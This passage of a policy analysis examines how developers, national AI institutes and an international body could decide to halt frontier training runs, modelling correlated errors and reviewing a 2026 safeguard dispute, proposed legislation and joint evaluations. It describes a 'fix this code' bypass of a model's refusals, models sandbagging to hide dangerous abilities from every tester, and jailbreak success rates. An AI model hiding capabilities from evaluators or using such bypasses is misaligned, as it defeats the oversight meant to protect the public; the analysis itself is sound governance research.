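These rates assume one decision per model, but a developer that saves a checkpoint every ten days would face six decisions in a 60-day run. If false alarms were independent across checkpoints, a harmless model would have a 52% chance of at least one false halt under the "any layer" rule, compared with 2.6% under two of three. In practice, a test that wrongly flags one checkpoint will often flag the next one too, so the real figures would be lower. But an agreement that sets a false-alarm target has to specify whether the target applies to each checkpoint or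 to the whole run.

### The developer as gatekeeper

This assumes that every layer examines every model. In a chain of referrals, the upper layers may see only the models that the developer has found to be over the threshold. The developer then acts like the lower bureau in a hierarchy, and the upper layers don't examine the models it clears.

The system's detection rate can't be higher than the developer's, because each layer passes on only the cases it confirms. In the example, the developer doesn't pass on 20 of the 50 models that have crossed the threshold, so even a perfect institute and international body would catch only the other 30. With their actual detection rates of 0.8 each, they catch about 19. This is the same result as under the "all must agree" rule, even if none of the drafters wanted unanimity.

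When the developer decides which models to refer, the national institutes and the international body can estimate its false alarms by retesting those models, but they have no information about its misses. A developer with a detection rate of 0.3 would look much like one whose models had seldom crossed the threshold.

The system catches many more crossings if the institute can test every model and open a case on its own initiative. Either the company or the institute can then send a case to the international body, which confirms or rejects the finding. The chance that the company or the institute notices a crossing is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.92, and the body confirms 80% of those cases, so the overall detection rate is about 0.74. The false-alarm rate is about 0.003. Out of 50 crossings, the system catches 37 instead of 19, with only three false halts among the other 950 models.

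If the lower layers could also order a provisional halt, they would stop 46 of the 50 dangerous models at first, and the international body would mistakenly let nine of those resume. They would also briefly stop about 66 harmless models. The international body's misses would then be the biggest weakness, so an agreement with this design should probably put more effort into improving that body's access to evidence than into adding a third opinion in the lower layers.

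### When the layers make the same mistakes

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the example. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much can depend on it. If ten safety measures each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail in one case in ten billion. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

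People who work separately can still make related mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) reports a million tests of 27 versions of a program, written independently at two universities from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Developers, national institutes and an international body could make related mistakes in the same way if they all build their tests from one written threshold. If the threshold's wording leads all three to test for the wrong skill, having more teams will not correct the error.

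*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) offers a simple way to recompute the example. It models judges who sometimes err together and otherwise err independently. To fit layers with different error rates, we can assume that in a shared case an AI model is equally difficult for every layer to judge, so a weaker layer never catches a crossing that a stronger one misses. False alarms work the same way. Each layer keeps its original error rates, and only the overlap between the layers' errors changes.

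| Rule | Misses: independent | Misses: half shared | Misses: fully shared | False alarms: independent | False alarms: half shared | False alarms: fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer | 1.6% | 10.8% | 20% | 11.6% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Two of three | 16.8% | 18.4% | 20% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 5% |
| All three | 61.6% | 50.8% | 40% | 0.005% | 1.0% | 2% |

When all errors are shared, each rule does no better than a single layer. Much of the benefit of combining layers is already lost when half the errors are shared. The miss rate rises almost sevenfold under the rule that lets any layer stop a run, even though that rule was meant to prevent misses. The two-of-three rule was meant to prevent false alarms, but it produces six times as many, so only 61% of its halts are correct instead of 91%.

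Sharing evidence has a similar effect even if the layers interpret it separately. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that a majority of jurors cannot be more reliable than the evidence, however many jurors there are. Suppose the developer's test file points to the right answer for 80% of models that have crossed, and each layer interprets a file correctly 90% of the time. A single layer then detects 74% of crossings and a majority of three detects 78%. A majority of a thousand layers reading the same file would detect no more than 80%. An international body that only rereads the developer's results therefore adds much less than one that can have the tests repeated.

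Layers can also share mistakes through their tools. They would probably use AI models to grade the thousands of answers from a large test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much separate information such graders provide, using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three leading models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate at picking the better of two answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they therefore provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges (3 / 2.12). All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

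Buying graders from different companies may not help much. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, six leading models contained about as much information as 1.9 independent judges on one dataset and 2.0 on another. Adding five weaker open models raised these figures to 3.8 and 3.1. On the first dataset, though, a majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was slightly more accurate than a vote of all eleven.

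Running one grader several times is worse than combining different graders. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models and found that repeated votes by the same model were nearly identical. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 in the scores assumed to underlie their votes. Under the paper's formula for very large committees, judges with that correlation who are each right 80% of the time would reach a wrong majority verdict about 14% of the time. These figures come from benchmarks with known answers, and correlations between government institutes could be higher or lower.

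A model that deliberately underperforms in every test is the worst case, because every layer misses it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at the UK institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that future systems could mislead developers and auditors this way. Suppose one in five models that have crossed the threshold can hide the ability from everyone, and the detection rates in the example apply only to the rest. Even if any single layer can stop a run, the system then catches 79% of crossings instead of 98%. Out of 50 crossings, it misses about 11 instead of one. Another layer using similar tests would catch almost none of those 11.

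*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case that avoids this problem by relying on controls that work regardless of the model's ability. A capability trigger can't avoid it this way, because the finding is about ability. The layers would have to look for different kinds of evidence. For example, one institute could train the checkpoint further on a harmless equivalent of a dangerous task while another examines the model's internal workings. Their results would then be harder to compare, so an agreement might require a few common tests and let each layer design the rest.

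### Incentives, costs and unknown error rates

The formulas also use fixed error rates for each layer, but people may change their behaviour to suit the rule. In the Sah and Stiglitz model, screeners in a polyarchy demand stronger evidence before accepting a project than screeners in a hierarchy do, because nobody will recheck a polyarchy screener's decision to accept. Similarly, an official whose finding would halt a run immediately would probably want more evidence than one whose finding needed confirmation. The difference between the rules could therefore be smaller in practice than in the example.

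The developer also has the most to lose from a halt of the three layers. If Tern's developer decided never to report a crossing, the "any layer" rule would still detect 96% of crossings, because the other two layers could act without it. The two-of-three rule would detect 64%, and a rule requiring all three would detect none. This is a strong argument against any rule that needs the developer's agreement.

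Unanimity may not even protect developers from false alarms. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who vote strategically. When a conviction has to be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who realizes this may take the others' votes as evidence of guilt and vote to convict despite private doubts. In the model, unanimity can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. Officials who publish their reasons might behave differently, but states shouldn't assume that requiring more signatures makes a false halt less likely.

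The choice of rule also depends on how bad each error is. Compared with two of three, the "any layer" rule prevents about 7.6 more misses per 1,000 models but causes about 106 more false halts. It is the better rule if a miss is at least 14 times as bad as a false halt. That ratio stays the same when half the errors are shared, because the two rules give identical results whenever the layers err together. If a miss could lead to a biological weapon that kills millions, it seems more than 14 times as bad as a false halt, even though a month's halt might cost a developer tens of millions of dollars. A government that considered false halts more harmful, perhaps because they would destroy support for the agreement, could reasonably prefer two of three.

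In Li and Hai's experiments, choosing a voting rule to suit the harm done by each type of error accounted for about 82% of the improvement over simple majority voting, and modelling the correlations accounted for the rest. This is mildly encouraging for treaty drafters, who can discuss those harms before they have any data on correlations.

Nobody has measured these error rates for real trigger findings, but researchers have measured them for narrower tasks. The automated graders in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) judged 16.4% of hazardous answers safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as hazardous, even though they were the best combination the benchmark's designers tried. The designers could calculate these rates because they had human judgements of each answer. There is no comparable set of models that everyone agrees have crossed a biology threshold.

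*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability and that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. This supports giving the layers in the example higher miss rates than false-alarm rates, but it doesn't show that a good institute would catch 80% of crossings.

Assuming a single detection rate may also be too simple. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which the chance of noticing a crossing depends on how far past the threshold the AI system is and how sensitive the tests are in that range. If sensitivity is constant, a layer that detects 80% of models at a certain distance past the threshold detects only 55% at half that distance and 96% at twice that distance. A trigger is meant to stop a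 run soon after the crossing, when detection is weakest in this model.

States could measure some of these errors before an agreement took effect. They could train several small models, give some of them a harmless skill that stands in for the dangerous one, and ask each layer to identify which models have it. Comparing the answers would show how often each layer erred and how often the layers erred on the same models. The results might not carry over to a frontier model that is better at hiding its capabilities.

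## When developers and government testers disagree

Suppose Tern's developer signs "not crossed" and the home state's institute signs "crossed". The agreement's voting rule determines whether training stops, but the developer and institute still have to find out who is right. How they can do that depends on what they disagree about.

The company and the institute may disagree about the measurement. The company might find that volunteers with Tern's help got six laboratory steps right, while the institute finds eight because it gave people more time or let Tern search the web. The two sides can settle this by repeating the trial under conditions they both accept.

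In the borderline version of Tern, the dispute was over what counts as "serious help", which more testing would not have settled. Someone has to interpret the threshold, and states could make that easier by adding worked examples to the agreement before any dispute arises.

The company might also argue that Tern helps nobody because it refuses dangerous requests. Testers can measure how often the refusals fail, but the agreement has to specify whether safeguards count when deciding if the trigger has been reached. For a trigger that applies during training, they probably shouldn't, because a checkpoint may have few safeguards and a thief who copied the weights could remove them with further training.

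Even if the two sides agree on all of this, they may differ on how much risk is acceptable. Tests can narrow the estimate of the risk, but whether to accept that risk in return for a model's benefits is a political choice. If the agreement leaves that choice open, the testers will end up making it.

All of these disagreements came up in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models worldwide. The dispute was about the safeguards on a released model, and the order did not forbid any training. Even so, this is the best-documented case of a developer and a government disagreeing about a dangerous capability.

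### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They were the same model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions, and Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government and the UK institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

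Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. Fable refused when they asked it to review flawed software for security issues, but it wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code" (Kahn, 2026, *'Fix this code'*). A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

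At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

David Sacks gave the administration's side the next day, which Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had declined, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Sacks thought a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable was clearly serious. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials went further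 and said that Amazon and five other companies had used Fable to access Mythos's full cyber abilities.

Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, known flaws. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

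The outside experts who spoke up mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and wrote "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). About 100 security professionals signed a letter calling on the government to lift the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. Most of the signatories other than Moussouris had presumably not read Amazon's report.

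Anthropic has better evidence on the measurement, because it named the models it compared and others could repeat the comparison. But it ran the tests itself, with a lot of money at stake. In late July, Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

Anthropic and the government talked daily. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had predicted this kind of drawback, writing that any attempt at a fix "would only weaken the model for defense". According to Anthropic, CAISI, as the American institute was then called, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, it is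 hard to explain the shutdown on technical grounds.

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable returned on 1 July. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

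### The export-control letter

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that precedes an ordinary rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad.

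Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither fits well, because a user of a hosted model sends a prompt and gets an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself took the view that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter used a rule about a defined set of countries to restrict foreigners from every country, and did not explain which military uses the models enabled. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers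 the legal framework plausible on its face but thinks it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export.

No public standard governed the decision. Ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which expressly avoids mandatory licensing of AI models. The letter was secret until Bloomberg obtained a copy. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter mentioned the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave Anthropic no details of the security concern.

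Anthropic could not appeal in the usual way either. The export-control statute (text on GovInfo) exempts most decisions made under it from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued anyway on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had needed to review the letter. When asked whether his bureau had analysed the risk itself, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing scheme.

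### What the two sides lacked

Neither side had an agreed threshold to apply. Anthropic acknowledged that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a bypass, and has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft grades a bypass from 0 to 4 based on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can discover it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores.

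Given Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's bypass would presumably score 0 under the draft, so a government should be wary of adopting the draft unchanged. The draft's baseline also moves as other tools improve. In Anthropic's example, a bypass that let a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but would count for nothing today. A moving baseline makes sense for product safeguards, but a halt trigger needs a fixed one, as in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

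The two sides didn't share their evidence at the start. On 12 June Anthropic had only "verbal evidence" from the government and a report it believed was the basis for the order. They also had no neutral tester. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and Anthropic had chosen Moussouris. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat". The UK institute already knew Fable's safeguards and would have been more neutral.

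The government set no deadline and did not say what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they ask whether other public models have the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and who can restore access and by what criteria. A halt agreement should answer most of these questions in advance.

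Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that even if the order was justified, improvising it without due process for the company was a serious problem. Ma reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might now be less inclined to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. That would badly weaken a system that relies on developers' referrals.

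### Retests and referees

A joint retest is the easiest way to resolve a disagreement about measurement. In June, testers from both sides could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable, Mythos and several weaker models and counted the flaws each model found. That might have taken only days, and it would have shown whether the bypass gave access to anything the weaker models couldn't do. Developers and government testers have worked together before. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's safeguards, before and after release.

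For Tern, the protocol would specify the checkpoint's hash, the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring and the result that counts as a crossing. The two sides would have to agree on it before seeing the new results, because otherwise each would favour the conditions that suited it. If a dispute is about safeguards, the testers should keep the original version as well as the repaired one, because testing only the repaired version can't show who was right about the original. Anthropic ended its dispute with a new classifier, but Tern's developer could not end a dispute over capability that way, because a classifier does not remove an ability from the weights.

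The protocol also has to specify whose finding stands if the retest is inconclusive. If missing a real crossing is much worse than halting by mistake, the institute's finding of "crossed" should stand, at least until someone can interpret the result. Training would ideally pause during the retest. A cyber test might need a week or two, but a new trial with volunteers would take longer. The company would object to paying for idle chips over what might be the institute's mistake.

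A retest won't settle a disagreement over what "serious help" means. The two sides could take that question to a technical referee, an expert or panel they had both accepted before the dispute. An expert whom one side picks during a dispute is unlikely to persuade the other, as the reaction to Moussouris shows.

Rasser proposes an American agency that would accredit several competing evaluators. The agency would carry out a 72-hour review when faced with a credible, acute threat, and could then order a temporary restriction. An independent evaluator would have to validate the finding, and the agency would issue a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and the restriction would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Rasser would also match the remedy to the problem, so a narrow bypass might need only a patch and monitoring.

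Three days is very little time to test a frontier model. Rasser responds that the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already held from testing before release. That could work for a software exploit, but a claim that Tern can now help with virology would probably need new trials. If those took longer than 30 days, training would resume by default. This default protects companies from slow reviews, but it is risky when a danger takes a long time to measure.

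### The FRONTIER Act's route to court

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a legal procedure for these disputes. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan lists it as pending in a House committee.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from Rep. Trahan's office, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". The Secretary could therefore stop a training run, which the June letter did not do. But this power depends on the model's risk rather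 than its capability, so Tern's developer could argue that a well-guarded checkpoint does not yet endanger anyone.

The bill also allows something close to a retest. The largest developers would have to hire government-licensed outside assessors, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary. Developers would choose their assessors, so the quality of the licensing would matter a great deal. Under a similar Illinois law, companies pay their auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

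Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Tern's developer on day 30 of the dispute. The company would normally have received notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary considered the danger too urgent. Training stops when the order arrives. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of proof and must show the company all the information behind the order.

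The provisional order lapses within 45 days unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order that includes a written finding and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Tern could therefore stand idle from day 30 to day 165 before the Secretary had to justify the halt again.

The company can go to court only after a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington must then act as fast as it can, but training stays stopped unless the court orders otherwise. The burden has in effect moved to the company, because the court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A judge would check that the Secretary had followed the procedure and given sensible reasons, but would be unlikely to reconsider whether two extra laboratory steps counted as serious help.

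Disagreements about measurement and meaning would therefore mostly end at the hearing, where the Secretary, who in June was Lutnick, makes the final decision. The bill would have given Anthropic deadlines, reasons and the evidence, but not a neutral judge of the technical question. It doesn't require the Secretary to apply published test methods unless the Secretary has published some.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not prevent another letter like the one in June, which cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could argue that diversion is a separate ground for restricting a model.

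### Taking the dispute to the international body

One country's courts and referees would do little to reassure a rival country. If Tern's institute finds that the trigger has been reached and its government agrees, the government can use whatever power it has to stop the run, and the international body only has to confirm the finding. The body is more useful when the government sides with the company against its own testers, or when the company reports that the trigger has been reached and the institute disagrees. In both cases the government might prefer to let the run continue, so the agreement should require it to refer the case to the body.

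The home state may not present the developer's case fairly, so the developer would need a right to submit its own evidence to the panel.

Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government, while Miotti and Wasil would put it on the developer. An agreement could divide the burden by requiring the institute to produce a result that others can reproduce, and then requiring the developer, which has the model and the records, to show why that result does not mean the trigger has been reached. If the panel takes a month, as in the earlier example, training either continues for that month or stops under a provisional halt.

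### When the evidence is secret

Officials may object that none of these procedures can work when the evidence concerns weapons. A transcript of a model giving useful help with a pathogen contains some of the instructions for making it. If an institute tells a company exactly which answers alarmed its experts, it also reveals which steps those experts consider difficult. A rival state on an international panel would learn the same thing.

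This objection is strong for biological weapons, but it explains little of what happened in June. Moussouris publicly described Amazon's method within days, and it was essentially a three-word prompt. Anthropic and Congress were mostly asking for information that would not have helped an attacker, such as the standard, the timeline and the name of the person who would decide.

Governments can also separate the secret parts of a case from the rest. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would publish final orders and explain any redactions, and Congress could receive a classified annex. The four House members offered to hold a classified meeting. Rasser's agency would issue both public and classified assessments and have its own computers for classified work.

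The bill's hearing procedure requires the Secretary to give the developer all the information behind an order, with no exception for classified material. The Secretary would have to show the company any classified intelligence or make the case without it. A referee with a security clearance could read the secret evidence and tell both sides whether it supported the finding, but the company would have to trust a judgement it couldn't check.

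An international panel would find these disagreements harder to settle, because the United States and China will not share their knowledge of biological weapons with each other's experts. The panel could instead look at tests on harmless equivalents of the dangerous tasks. But someone has to confirm that these are fair substitutes, and that may require secret knowledge.

An agreement could let a state start a short halt based on secret evidence, but require the state to show that evidence to a neutral examiner before the halt became final. A state that refused would have to let the developer resume, even if the state was right about the danger.

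## When national institutes reach different findings

Two competent institutes can test the same model in the same month and get different scores, even when neither has a national company to protect. The American, British and Singaporean institutes did so in October and November 2024, in the international network's first joint test. They used Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, and easy public tests because they wanted to compare methods.

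### Why the scores differed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested the same model on school maths problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. Singapore measured 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to the software that picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

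On a reading test scored out of 100, the American team spent extra time improving its prompts and had the model reason before answering. Its score was 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore's team and 73.3 for the UK's. In this case the scores differed because the teams had made different choices, not because of a bug. The network suggested reporting a range of scores across prompting methods, and discussed registering methods in advance. It also warned that scores can depend on the exact version of the model and on whether testers use a compressed copy.

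For a halt trigger, the highest of these scores is usually the most informative, because a trigger concerns what a model can do. A model that reaches 82.7 with good prompts has that ability even if two other teams failed to bring it out. The exception is a high score caused by a flaw in the test, such as answers that leaked into the training data.

The network ran two larger exercises in 2025. The table leaves out a cybersecurity part of the February exercise.

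| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, general knowledge | 14, in one test |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | About 700 prompts on five types of harm | 10 |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | The same nine | Two unnamed models as agents, two as graders | 156 per language | 9 |
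| July 2025, hacking | UK, EU and Australia ran the tests | Two unnamed open models | 119 challenges | English |

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the February exercise, the models' safeguards in other languages were within about 10–15% of their English results. But human graders sometimes changed their scores when they saw the same case again. The models also tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, so a grader looking for a clear "no" could misread a safe answer as unsafe.

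Grading was harder still in July, when the models acted as agents with simulated tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI graders with people. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which people counted as a failure and some AI graders as a pass. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. An institute that relied on AI graders could therefore reach a different finding from one that used human graders, and which institute was stricter could depend on the language.

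The language of the test also affected the results. On fraud, both models behaved less safely in Farsi than in English, by 17 and 15 percentage points. But on data leaks, the smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi.

In the hacking tests, the number of attempts strongly affected the results. One model had ten attempts at each of 79 challenges, and it solved 45 of them on some attempts but not others. An institute that allowed one attempt and one that counted any success in ten could disagree about more than half of the challenges. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered for one model but hardly at all for the other. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the sensitive model's average score on the same challenges by about 39%. The report's summary reverses which model was sensitive, so an international panel would have good reason to ask for the raw results too.

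Other choices mattered less than the testers expected. Raising the limit on the text a model could process and produce from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens led to almost no extra successes, although Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models. When testers removed one of the agents' tools, the agents mostly found simple workarounds.

Faults in the test environment were more serious. One prompt referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Keyword searches found signs of environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Two institutes whose test environments have different bugs could easily reach different findings on a borderline model.

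### Limits of the joint exercises

The exercises' stated aim was to improve methods, so nobody had to decide whether a model had crossed a trigger threshold, and no government stood to lose a training run. The institutes resolved the maths discrepancy by being open with each other, but they might be less open in a dispute over Tern.

The exercises also involved fewer separate tests than the lists of participants suggest. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in July. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any exercise. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for July, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system. If several institutes sign a finding based on one institute's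 run, they all repeat any errors in that run.

The United States did not take part in the July exercise, and China is not a member of the network. The exercises therefore offer no direct evidence on how the two main rivals would reconcile their results.

### American and Chinese evaluations

President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That gap is too large for minor differences in prompts to explain. But CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the work as an evaluation of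 "American vs. adversary AI". That description would make it easy for a Chinese official to dismiss the technical results as well.

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to check that it had set up the model correctly. V4 scored 90% on that test and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

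CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which is good reason to doubt that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad. It also acknowledged that its scores on a public coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets. But keeping a test private, which keeps its answers out of training data, also means that a rival such as DeepSeek cannot rerun it to check the result.

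In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found its cyber abilities significantly below those of the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026). The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The second institute's signature makes the finding more credible, but it is not an independent check, because the signatories are allies and published a joint evaluation.

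A treaty panel would also need to do more work to use their finding, because it compares Kimi K3 with other models rather than with the fixed threshold a trigger needs. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. That result would meet a threshold that counts any success, but not one that requires reliable success.

Chinese researchers test American models too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 alongside Chinese models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of frontier-risk tests developed mainly at institutes in Beijing. Both are research publications, not Chinese government findings. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building a state-led safety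 benchmark in July 2026, but the concerns it addresses include data leaks and false answers.

Rankings can appear to conflict when they measure different things. *DeepSight* (2026), a safety-testing toolkit, ranked 14 models on frontier risks and put Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking first with 74.9%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 73.1%. A few months earlier, CAISI had found that Kimi K2 Thinking lagged behind the leading American models. Both can be right because CAISI measured ability and the toolkit measured safety. A less capable model may look safer because it can do less harm, which might help explain why GPT-4o, a much older model, came second in the toolkit's ranking. Institutes in a halt agreement would have to measure the same thing before anyone could tell whether their findings conflicted.

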